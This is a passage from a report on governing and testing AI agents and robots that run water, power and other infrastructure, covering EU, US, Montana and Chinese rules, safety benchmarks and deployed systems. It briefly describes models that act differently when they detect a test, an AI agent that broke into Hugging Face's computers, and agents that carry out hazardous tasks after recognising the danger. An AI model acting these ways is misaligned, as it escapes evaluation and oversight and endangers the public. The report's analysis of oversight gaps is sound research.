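| September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws under the new Product Liability Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including water and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, and matching requirements for machinery |
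| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last date matters because the high-risk duties apply to a system supplied before then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers a type of system rather than an individual copy, so one lawful installation before the date also exempts later copies. A vendor that installs its agent at one pumping station in November 2027 could install the same agent at the other 199 stations in 2029 without meeting the new duties, as long as it left the design unchanged.

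AI products rarely stay unchanged for two years, so the exemption may matter less than it appears to. Replacing the language model inside an agent would probably count as a significant change and end the exemption, though the amended article does not mention models. This would give vendors a reason to keep selling agents with old models. Product liability law gives them a reason to update, because a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a missing security update. A small security fix would presumably satisfy the liability rules without ending the exemption.

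### Robots and the Machinery Regulation

Robots are classed as high-risk under a different rule. Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product laws, and AI used as a safety component of a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs third-party assessment. The AI Act applies in full to products in Section A of the annex. Most of it does not apply directly to products in Section B, which include cars, trains and aircraft. Lawmakers are supposed to write similar requirements into the law for each of those products.

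The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which affects most robots in factories, warehouses and plants. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give the same level of protection as the AI Act's and apply by 2 August 2028. For some other products in Section B, the amendments provide for such requirements only "in due course". A government can allow these products to be tested in real conditions before the requirements exist, but it must set up a framework for the tests and notify the Commission.

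In the meantime, from January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will cover safety functions that use machine learning and change their own behaviour, and will require an outside body to assess them. It also requires an autonomous machine's control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. An engineer can define both for a robot that inspects one tunnel, but a humanoid sold to do whatever its owner asks has no obvious task to define. Mondaq makes a similar point about how hard it is to tell a defined purpose from open-ended use.

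Supporters of extending sector rules can count the move as a success, since machine inspectors will apply one set of requirements instead of two. The move also puts software agents and robots under different laws. The AI Act may apply in full to a software agent that changes a valve setting in a waterworks, while most of the requirements for a robot that physically turns the valve come from the Machinery Regulation. The exception is a robot whose AI is also a safety component of the water supply, which falls under the AI Act's Annex III.

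### Who becomes the provider

Few companies that build robots or plant software train their own large models. They usually adapt someone else's, which raises the legal question of who is responsible for the result. The table shows who is likely to be responsible in some common cases.

| What the company does | Its likely position |
|---|---|
| Buys a finished agent and uses it as instructed | Deployer |
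| Builds an agent on a general-purpose model and sells it under its own name | Provider |
| Builds the same agent for its own pumps | Provider and deployer |
| Lets an office assistant control pumps whose failure would endanger people | Provider, because the new purpose makes the assistant high-risk |
| Retrains a high-risk agent in a way the original assessment did not foresee, affecting its compliance | Provider, because of a substantial modification |
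| Puts a model into a robot that counts as machinery | Mainly a manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation |

Under the third and fourth rows, a water company would have to write the technical documentation and assess the system's compliance itself, which could surprise a company that thinks of itself as a customer.

When a customer turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider stops being the legal provider of that system. The customer will still need information that only the original provider has. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A provider that breaks this rule can be fined.

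The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Vendors of general-purpose assistants have good reason to include this in their terms. A water company that made the change anyway would take on all of a provider's duties without any right to the original provider's help. This might discourage companies from connecting office software to pumps, which may be a good thing.

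A company that builds on a model is in a better position than one that builds on a finished system, because the model's supplier must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the company needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

These rules apply less clearly to robots. The amendments list the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation, but the list omits the article on cooperation between original and new providers. A robot maker may therefore have to rely on its contract and on the general documentation that the Act requires from model developers. It might have the most trouble getting information about weaknesses that matter only in a machine, since the developer may never have tested the model in one.

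### Liability and cybersecurity

The AI Act sets conditions for supplying and using a system, but compensation for damage such as a flooded house comes under other laws. The Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products, and a manufacturer stays liable for defects that updates introduce. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, which is hard when nobody can explain why a model did what it did. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link, and the manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption.

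Only private individuals can claim compensation under the directive. The owner of a flooded house could claim for the damage, but the water company could not claim for its own ruined pumps and would have to rely on its contract with the vendor. Before a flood, the directive's only effect is to give manufacturers a reason to be careful.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products, from cameras to industrial controllers. Manufacturers already have to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Most of the law's other requirements, including security by design, apply from December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

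Infrastructure operators have further duties under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. They must manage security risks and report significant incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The directive on critical entities adds duties on physical resilience. Mondaq points out that a hacked robot can be a security incident, a safety risk and a supply disruption at the same time. Its operator could have to deal with several authorities at once while staff are still trying to stop the robot.

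### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. As Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the definition covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
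- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "irreversible" excludes many serious disruptions from the definition. If an agent lets a tank run dry and a town has no water for six hours, the disruption is serious, but the company can reverse it by refilling the tank. Read literally, the definition might not even cover a national blackout that ended the next day, unless the blackout caused deaths or damage. The provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption within two days of learning of it, compared with 15 days for most other serious incidents.

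A purely digital breach may also fall outside the definition. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers, as happened to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, might injure nobody, damage no property and interrupt no essential service. The incident might count as a breach of fundamental rights if the agent took personal data, but it might not count if the agent took only passwords and program code. Such a breach could still be the most useful warning a regulator would get, because an agent that can break into an office network may need only a few more steps to reach the controls of a pump.

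Other laws fill part of this gap. NIS2 or the Cyber Resilience Act may require a report of the break-in, and the AI Act has a separate reporting duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. But a report to a cybersecurity agency may not reach the people who supervise AI in waterworks.

Near misses are a larger omission. In the earlier example of 200 pumping stations, the AI makes about 2,100 wrong adjustments a year and the interlocks stop all but 21. The stopped errors cause no harm, so they are not serious incidents. The provider should learn of them through its own monitoring, but a regulator that relied on incident reports would miss 99% of the evidence that the model was unreliable. The regulator could also miss a fault shared by every station until the interlocks failed to stop the resulting errors.

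### Guidance from nine security agencies

The guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and eight other agencies issued in December 2025 goes into more detail about plants than any of these laws. The agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They set out four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely.
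2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and protect the plant's data.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that the plant can run when the AI fails.

The agencies place predictive models near the equipment and language models in the business networks. They also warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

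For systems that influence equipment directly, the agencies advise limiting active control without a human in the loop. This is stricter than the AI Act, which can be satisfied by a person who watches and can intervene. The agencies also recommend sending data out of the plant to the AI instead of giving the AI a permanent connection into the plant. If an operator followed this advice closely, the pump agent would recommend settings but have no permanent connection through which to change them.

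Some of the agencies' advice would be useful in a contract. Owners should ask vendors where their products use AI, whether those products can work without a constant internet connection, and how to turn the AI features off. Vendors should tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, which would help fill the gap in reports of near misses. The agencies also want logs to distinguish the AI from human users, so that an investigator can tell whether the AI or a person changed a set point.

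The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that any action under it is voluntary. NSA (2025), a summary of the guidance for the US National Security Agency, recommends integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks, which is blunter than the wording in the full text. Ignoring this recommendation would not itself break any rule, although a court or an insurer might later ask a company why it had done so.

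The agencies acknowledge that owners have few standards to follow. They write that international technical standards for AI are broadly designed for office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for plants. This supports people who say that existing rules fit these systems badly, which is a different complaint from saying that no rules apply.

### Grid standards in the United States

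US power companies must follow the NERC CIP security standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. The standards protect computers according to how much the grid depends on them, regardless of what software they run, so the standards should also apply to an AI agent with an account on a covered control system.

The stronger security rules cover only medium- and high-impact systems. NERC (2026) found, in a plan for revising the standards, that most of the operational technology used for generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside those categories. This equipment includes many smaller wind, solar and battery plants, which face lighter security requirements. An AI agent that managed many small plants could affect the grid as much as one big power station does, even though each plant counted as low-impact.

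Recent federal orders address other problems. FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved changes to 11 of the security standards to account for virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several simulated ones. In July, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) required NERC to submit standards for computational loads by the end of the year. That order concerns large computing sites, such as data centres, as consumers of electricity, rather than the use of AI to run the grid.

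### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers AI that controls infrastructure, though its main purpose is to limit regulation. The act restricts the state's power to interfere with the private ownership and lawful use of computing resources. Restrictions that infringe on rights to property and free expression must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

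One section of the Act requires a company that lets a "critical" AI system control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The company has to consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's framework for AI risks, when writing the policy. But it doesn't have to write the policy until after it deploys the system, and the Act doesn't name a regulator to read the policy or set a penalty for failing to write one.

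The bill was much stronger when it was introduced in the Montana Legislature. It required the company to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test its fallback plan and review it every year. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill. Most participants in the debate over human authority could have supported the original version, since it left the company free to use AI and required only that people be able to take over.

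The definitions narrow the law further. An AI system is critical only if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and the Act does not define that phrase. The Act excludes systems intended for a narrow procedural task, and a vendor might claim that software that adjusts a water level qualifies. It also excludes tools that give information or recommendations in natural language, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content, so a chatbot that advised operators would probably be exempt.

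A later legislature could pass a stricter law, but a state agency or city that wanted to require a shutdown switch might have to justify it under the Act's compelling-interest test. The Act expressly lists requiring a risk management policy as a compelling interest but does not list requiring a switch, though the list is open-ended.

Other states could copy the approach from ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, which contains the same list of compelling interests. The act is a model bill from an organisation that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers. A similar bill in New Hampshire did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

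### China's standard system for robots

China's government has begun with technical standards. In 2026 a committee under its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a "standard system" for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, a plan of which standards the industry needs and how they fit together. It has six parts: common foundations, brain-like and intelligent computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics.

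The plan does not by itself oblige a robot maker to do anything. Chinese law separates mandatory standards from recommended ones, and companies can generally choose whether to follow the recommended ones unless a regulation or contract requires them. Shared standards for parts and interfaces also serve industry by making robots cheaper to build. The safety standards could still become important if the government made them mandatory or large buyers insisted on them. But the plan is organised around robots, so it does not clearly cover a software agent that changes pump settings.

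### An agent at a water utility

Suppose a drinking water company wants an AI agent to choose the start and stop levels at its 200 pumping stations. It buys the agent from a vendor that built it on another firm's language model, and installs it in 2028. The agent's stated purpose is to save electricity.

In the EU, the vendor first has to decide whether the agent is a safety component. Saving electricity is performance optimisation, so the vendor may start by assuming the agent is excluded. It then has to ask whether a failure would endanger health and safety. A failure probably would at a station that could flood a busy road or leave a hospital without water, but perhaps not at one with a reliable overflow switch and plenty of stored water. If the vendor sells one product for all 200 stations, the safest course would be to treat the agent as high-risk, or to exclude the dangerous stations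 in its instructions.

In Montana, the company would have to check whether its stations are on the list of critical infrastructure facilities, which the Act takes from another state law. It would also have to decide whether changing a pump's start level fits the definition of a consequential decision. It could not rely on the grid's security standards, because they do not cover waterworks.

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, a federal law, requires drinking-water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers and automated systems, and to prepare an emergency response plan. They must review both every five years. These requirements are not specific to AI, and a water company could install an AI agent just after one review and wait almost five years for the next.

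The table assumes that the agent is high-risk in the EU and critical in Montana.

| Question | EU | Montana |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen before the agent starts? | The vendor manages risks, tests and documents the agent, and assesses its compliance | Nothing specific to AI |
| Does an outside body have to check it? | No | No |
| Must people be able to stop it? | Yes | No; legislators removed this from the bill |
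| What does the water company have to do? | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, keep logs, manage security risks | Write a risk management policy after deployment |
| Who has to hear about a damaging flood? | The authorities, through a serious incident report | Nobody, under this Act |
| Who has to hear about errors that interlocks stop? | Nobody outside the vendor's own monitoring | Nobody |
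| Does anyone have to report how many stations share the model? | No | No |

If the agent is not high-risk, most of the requirements in the EU column do not apply. The water company would still have its duties under NIS2, and the vendor could still be liable for a defective product, but nobody would have to design the agent for human oversight. The exemption for existing systems would have a similar effect if the vendor had supplied the same agent to any customer in the EU before 2 December 2027 and had not changed its design significantly since.

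Montana's Right to Compute Act could also add little to a water company's obligations. It accepts a plan prepared under federal requirements as compliance, and it does not expressly require that plan to address AI. The company could argue that its existing emergency response plan is enough, even if its staff wrote it years before anyone thought of connecting a language model to the pumps.

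## What controlled experiments show

In tests, AI models can usually name a physical danger described in words. They do much worse when they have to notice it through a camera and change their plans in response. The latest models can set up an unfamiliar robot in minutes but still struggle with fine control. Most of these experiments used simulated homes or small robots, so they apply to power and water systems only indirectly.

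### Hazards in a simulated home

Suppose a robot has to put an apple on a plate and finds that the plate is dirty. If it wipes the plate after putting the apple on it instead of before, the kitchen looks the same at the end, but the apple has touched the dirt.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that checks each step as well as the final state. It has 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 risks. At every step the model receives images of the room from five virtual cameras and picks one of 18 actions, such as opening a door or wiping a surface. Lu and colleagues ran the models with two instructions, a general reminder to consider hazards and a request to list the hazards before making a plan.

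| Model | Tasks finished, general reminder | Finished safely | Tasks finished, hazards listed first | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 53.8% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5% | 33.8% | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 56.3% | 33.8% |

Across all the models, listing hazards first raised the share of safety conditions they met by an average of 9.3% and lowered task success by 9.4%. The table suggests that this drop in task success does not always mean fewer tasks done safely, although it is usually cited as evidence that safety reasoning makes robots less useful. GPT-4o finished just as many tasks safely as before, while its unsafe completions fell from 47.5% of all tasks to 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished nearly as many tasks as before, and more of them safely. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished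 fewer tasks safely.

However, an agent that doesn't finish a task can still be unsafe. GPT-4o missed about 31% of the safety conditions that its own actions had triggered, even after listing the hazards. In a plant, stopping halfway can also do harm, for instance if an agent restarts only three of six pumps after a power cut.

The models were much better at taking precautions after a risky action than before one. With the general reminder, GPT-4o met 81.5% of the conditions that apply after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but only 16.7% of those that apply beforehand, such as wiping the plate. Lu and colleagues think this is because a model can work out that the stove is on from its written list of past actions, but has to see that the plate is dirty. When the researchers drew boxes around the visible objects, the models named more of the hazards. Asking the models to describe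 the scene in their own words did not help.

In a third version, Lu and colleagues told the models which conditions to satisfy. GPT-4o then met 91.2% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 92.2%, so these models could avoid most hazards once someone had pointed them out. GPT-4o still finished only 67.5% of its tasks safely, because a run fails if the model misses even one condition or doesn't complete the task.

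These models are now old, and each was tested on at most 161 scenarios. A score of 34% from 161 runs has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences in the table, but it does not explain the large gap between finishing a task and finishing it safely.

*EMBGuard* (2026) reuses the scenarios to test a guardrail for robot plans, but keeps only the conditions that must hold before an action. This focus is sensible because the models did worst on those conditions, but it means the guardrail's scores cannot be compared with the original ones.

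### From naming a danger to acting on it

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests hazard recognition separately from the decisions that should follow. For *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) turned injury reports from US emergency departments into written scenes and short generated videos. They also generated pictures of objects that a robot with certain limits could or could not handle. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

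| What the model had to do | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most likely injury in a written scene, from four options | 319 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% |
| Judge how a proposed action would change the risk | The same 319 | Best models about 74% |
| Pick the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | 287 | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of videos |
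| Point only at objects the robot may handle | 164 | Models broke the robot's limits in 38.6% to 75% of pictures |

In the last test, a model might be told that its robot can lift 10 kilograms with each arm and nothing over 20 kilograms. The model has to judge from the picture which objects are too heavy. In another example, the robot has a simple clamp for a hand and must not lift anything that would swing round in its grip. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to hold the object. No robot lifted anything in the test, and the scoring is strict, since a single wrong point in a picture counts as a violation.

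This result differs from that of the household test, in which models obeyed over 90% of the safety conditions once they knew them. A household condition such as "turn off the stove" names the object and the action, while "lift nothing over 20 kilograms" leaves the model to work out which objects the rule covers. Both results are consistent with models that can follow a specific instruction but often fail to connect a general rule with what the camera shows. A rule such as "leave enough spare room in the tank for a storm" is also general, and an agent would have to apply it to a particular forecast and tank.

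Timing is a separate weakness. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice of the last moment to intervene was within 0.75 seconds of the human raters'. An error of that size could matter for a fast robot arm but not for a slowly filling tank.

Google's software generated the scenes, pictures and videos, which may have favoured Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less accuracy than its rivals when the dangers appeared on video instead of in text. But it also often failed the picture test, so any advantage did not hide the main problem.

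### Whether safer models have to be less useful

Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 extra pictures with worked reasoning. The model learned to list every object and mark whether each one satisfied the rule before answering. It broke the rules less often than any of the major models they tested, and its ability to point at the right things did not significantly change. Its reasoning also became about half as long, which is useful in a robot that has to respond quickly.

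This suggests that the loss of task success in the household test comes partly from adding safety instructions to a model not trained to use them. But the evidence is limited because the training and test pictures came from the same process, so the model may have learned to do well on that kind of picture without becoming more careful in general. Pointing at a safe object is also much easier than cleaning a kitchen.

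The smaller models that could run on a robot generally did worse than the large ones. Letting them reason for longer narrowed the gap, but a robot sometimes has to act before that reasoning would finish.

### Dangerous instructions

Other tests give the model a dangerous instruction and count how often it refuses. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews two of them, SafeAgentBench (2024) and AGENTSAFE (2025). SafeAgentBench has 750 tasks in a simulated home, 450 of them hazardous, and the agents refused only 5% to 10% of the hazardous ones. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that the most cautious of the eight systems tested refused 10%. In AGENTSAFE, even models that were good at seeing the hazards refused almost none of the 1,350 hazardous tasks.

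Better perception would not fix the failure in these results, because the model detects the danger and proceeds anyway. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues note in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) that safeguards developers train on text can also fail when the same model directs a robot, citing demonstrations on commercial robots.

Refusal is a less useful measure for an agent that runs a plant. Operators are much more likely to ask it to save electricity than to flood a street, and saving electricity is reasonable on most nights but dangerous before a storm. An agent that refused every instruction carrying any risk would also be useless as a controller, because running a pumping station always involves some risk.

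Sermanet and colleagues try to address both problems by giving robots a "constitution", a written set of rules for judging instructions. They report that automatically amending the rules can bring a model's judgements closer to the desired ones on their benchmark. The rules still have to work on scenes nobody anticipated when writing them.

### What the newest models can do

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a new family of robot models and introduced a test called ASIMOV-Agentic (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). It measures whether a model refuses to send unsafe commands to the robot's other software, recognises an impossible task, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. These tasks are closer to what a model would need to do in a plant than answering multiple-choice questions about injuries.

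*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planning model in the Gemini Robotics family stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and restarted it only when the area was clear. It also reports better safety scores than the previous version and competing models. The announcement does not give the number of trials, so it shows that the model can stop the robot but not how often it fails to.

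Google DeepMind is more cautious in its advice to customers. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this kind of stopping as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including transportation and anything else where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. A company that followed this advice would not let the model set pump levels at a station that could flood a road.

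A better score would not remove the need for local checks. *ARC* (2026) calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour and doesn't determine what a specific robot should be allowed to do at a specific site. That conclusion favours *ARC*'s own proposal, a certification scheme to fill the gap, but it is sound because the danger also depends on the site's interlocks.

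Researchers are also starting to test what happens after something goes wrong. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) covers governance, recovery and safe upgrades, which are closer to a plant manager's concerns than whether a robot can recognise an everyday hazard such as hot coffee.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

Experiments with real machines have mostly tested whether a model can operate them at all. For *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited eight of its own staff who were not robotics experts and randomly divided them into two teams of four. It asked each team to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, but allowed only one team to use Claude.

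The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six, after a hint from the organisers. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

With only two teams, the difference could partly reflect who was on them. Anthropic also points out that its staff use Claude every day, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

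The experiment nearly caused an accident when the team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. Anthropic blames the team's arithmetic rather than the model. Even so, the incident shows how a command that is harmless in an empty room can be dangerous with people nearby. A simple distance sensor wired to the motors could have stopped the robot in time.

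Anthropic repeated part of the experiment without the human teams. In an earlier attempt in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 alone could not connect to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the same kind of robot to Claude Opus 4.7 and ran three trials. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

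The comparison exaggerates the model's lead over people in general, because the human teams were beginners. A researcher with more robotics experience later programmed the robot to fetch the ball. Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but had too little control to fetch it. A researcher also approved the model's commands, so the experiment tested a system with a human in the loop.

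To fetch the ball, the robot must see that the ball has gone off course, work out how the last push caused this, and correct the next one. This is a control loop, like the one that keeps the liquid in a tank at the right level. Opus 4.7 was much better at connecting the equipment than at running the loop. This weakness would matter less in a plant where the agent only changes set points, because a conventional controller would run the fast loop.

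### Passing the butter

In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, measured how well language models direct a robot around a home or office. Many robots use a language model for planning and a vision-language-action model for movement, and Butter-Bench tests only the planning. DIGITIMES reports that Andon Labs used a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot 4, and tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

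The job was to respond helpfully when someone asked a robot to pass the butter. The researchers split it into smaller tasks that tested abilities such as navigation, visual understanding and dealing with people. For comparison, people steered the robot from a computer, using the same controls as the models. The best model scored 40%, while the people averaged 95%.

This is a fairer comparison than Project Fetch because people had the same controls. They did well with them, so the robot's hardware was not the main obstacle. But the result dates from October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 was also the model that could not connect to the robot dog, so the score is weak evidence about the current generation of models.

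Newer experiments cover more machines. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave several language models control of simulated robots, a robot arm and a real robot dog, with commands that ranged from direct motor control to much more general instructions. This is close to the experiment needed to measure embodiment gain, Goemans and colleagues' term for the ability a model gains from being connected to a machine. The level of command also matters for infrastructure, because an agent that sets the tank level at which a pump starts needs very different skills from one that controls the pump motor directly.

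Anthropic has also developed Drone-Bench with Andon Labs, a test in which models must make a drone find and follow a target. Anthropic describes the ability to operate hardware as economically useful and a new area of risk. A model that can quickly learn to control an unfamiliar drone might also learn to control an unfamiliar pump. The pump may be harder, because water companies have good reason not to publish the kind of programming instructions that drone makers usually provide.

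### From kitchens to plants

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* finds that tests of embodied agents are concentrated in household simulators. A model that does badly in a simulated kitchen may not do badly in a pumping station. Difficulty recognising objects by sight hurt performance most in the household tests, but an agent that controls pumps mostly reads numbers. However, it also has to understand how a whole network of tanks will respond over several hours.

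Some results carry over more directly to inspection robots. Hansen and Xu report that their model can read ten types of instrument, including dials, digital displays and liquid thermometers. It was less reliable at estimating how far a task had progressed. It sorted video frames into five stages of completion with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing. If a robot closing a valve can't detect whether it is fully closed, a partly closed valve could go unnoticed until the next flood.

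Language models can also write or check the programs that controllers run. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, lists work on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that regulate equipment, among the checks that can replace physical trials. A model that writes such a program is easier to test than one that acts as the controller, because engineers can check the program's fixed rules before it runs any equipment.

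Attackers might use AI models too. Frenos, a security vendor, has studied how well AI can plan attacks, but the study was a simulation in which the AI was given information that a real attacker would first have to obtain.

A useful trial of an AI agent that runs pumps would compare it with the station's existing controller. Comparing it with an older model or a beginner wouldn't tell the company whether to install it. The trial could put the agent, the existing controller and an experienced operator through the same simulated year of storms, stuck gauges and lost connections, then record the overflows and electricity use under each. Repeating the simulation without the interlocks would show how many of the agent's mistakes they had kept from affecting the results.

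### What a run of successes can prove

If an AI pump controller completes 300 independent trials without a failure, the company certifying it can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. A controller that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But the company cannot rule out a failure rate just under 1%.

With a failure rate of 1%, a controller that adjusts the pumps every five minutes would make almost three wrong adjustments a day. If each trial counts as one adjustment, the table shows that a short run of successes rules out only high failure rates.

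| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Wrong adjustments a year at one station, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | About 66,400 |
| 30 | 9.5% | About 10,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 1,040 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 105 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10.5 |

Anthropic ran three trials with Opus 4.7, which are enough to show that a model can do something but give almost no information about how often it would fail. Ilie and colleagues call Claude "quite reliable" at the tasks it can do, and their three runs took similar times. But the success count alone, three out of three, is compatible with a model that fails more than half the time.

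The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and run in conditions like those in which the agent will work. Three hundred runs on dry days don't show how the agent will perform in a storm. A station with ten severe storms a year would need 30 years to record 300. A company with 200 stations would record them faster, but one storm can hit many stations at once, and those records would not count as independent trials.

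### Simulators and models that notice a test

A simulator can produce 300 storms without causing a real flood, which makes it the only practical way to test for rare events. But it contains only what its designers put in. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing changes in their simulated homes unless the robot changes it. This rules out events such as a child running into the kitchen. A simulated pumping station could leave out a worn pump, a blocked drain, or a technician who has switched a controller to manual and forgotten to tell anyone.

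Checking a simulator against reality takes a lot of work. Google's robotics researchers ran more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot to check a simulator that predicts what the robot's cameras would see, and those trials covered only five tasks. A water company can't deliberately overflow its tanks to check its simulator. It can compare the simulator with past records, but it has fewer records of the most damaging storms.

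A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The clues can be obvious, such as artificial-looking pictures or an instruction to think about hazards. The model might then be more careful than it would be in real operation, or it might take more risks because it treats the water system as simulated. In either case, a good test score would not reliably predict its behaviour in a plant.

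Engineers can reduce this problem by connecting the agent to live data from a real station and recording the settings it would choose, without letting it change anything. The agent then has fewer clues that it is in a test, and its mistakes do no harm. But the water level depends on the old controller's decisions instead of the agent's, so engineers can judge the agent's choices only one at a time. They would not see how the agent handles the consequences of its own mistakes until it controlled a real pump.

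## What systems already in use show

AI already adjusts some live infrastructure without a person approving each change. In the best-known examples, specialised models that predict or optimise operate within limits that engineers have set. Language models are used mainly to give advice, with a partial exception in driverless cars. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that built or bought the systems.

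| System | Kind of model | Advises or acts | Who can override it | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data-centre cooling | Neural networks that predict energy use | Acts | Site operators | About 30% less energy for cooling |
| Battery trading on power grids | Price forecasts and optimisation | Acts, through market bids | The battery's owner | Mainly revenue |
| Sewer valves in South Bend, Indiana | Optimisation software | Acts | The city | About 70% less overflow |
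| SMART air traffic tool | Predictive machine learning | Advises | Federal specialists and local managers | 180 flights rerouted, saving about 10 minutes each |
| Waymo's driverless cars | Learned driving models | Acts | Remote staff can assist | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile |
| Patrol robots at data centres | Navigation and anomaly detection | Walks by itself, but only reports | Security staff | Observer gives none |

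### Cooling plants

In 2016, Google DeepMind reported that neural networks trained on a data centre's past sensor readings could recommend settings that cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Staff had to check the recommendations and carry them out, and they told DeepMind that this took too much effort. By 2018, Google was letting the software change the settings itself.

The software reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and picks those that would use the least energy within its safety limits. It discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain. The site's own control system checks each instruction before carrying it out, and operators can return to the ordinary controls at any time. DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% within months, even though it had restricted the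 software to a narrow range of settings for safety.

This system closely resembles the hypothetical agent that sets pump levels to save electricity, except that it is not a language model. It also shows how an advisory system can gain authority because people find its advice tiring to follow, rather than because anyone has shown that those people are no longer needed.

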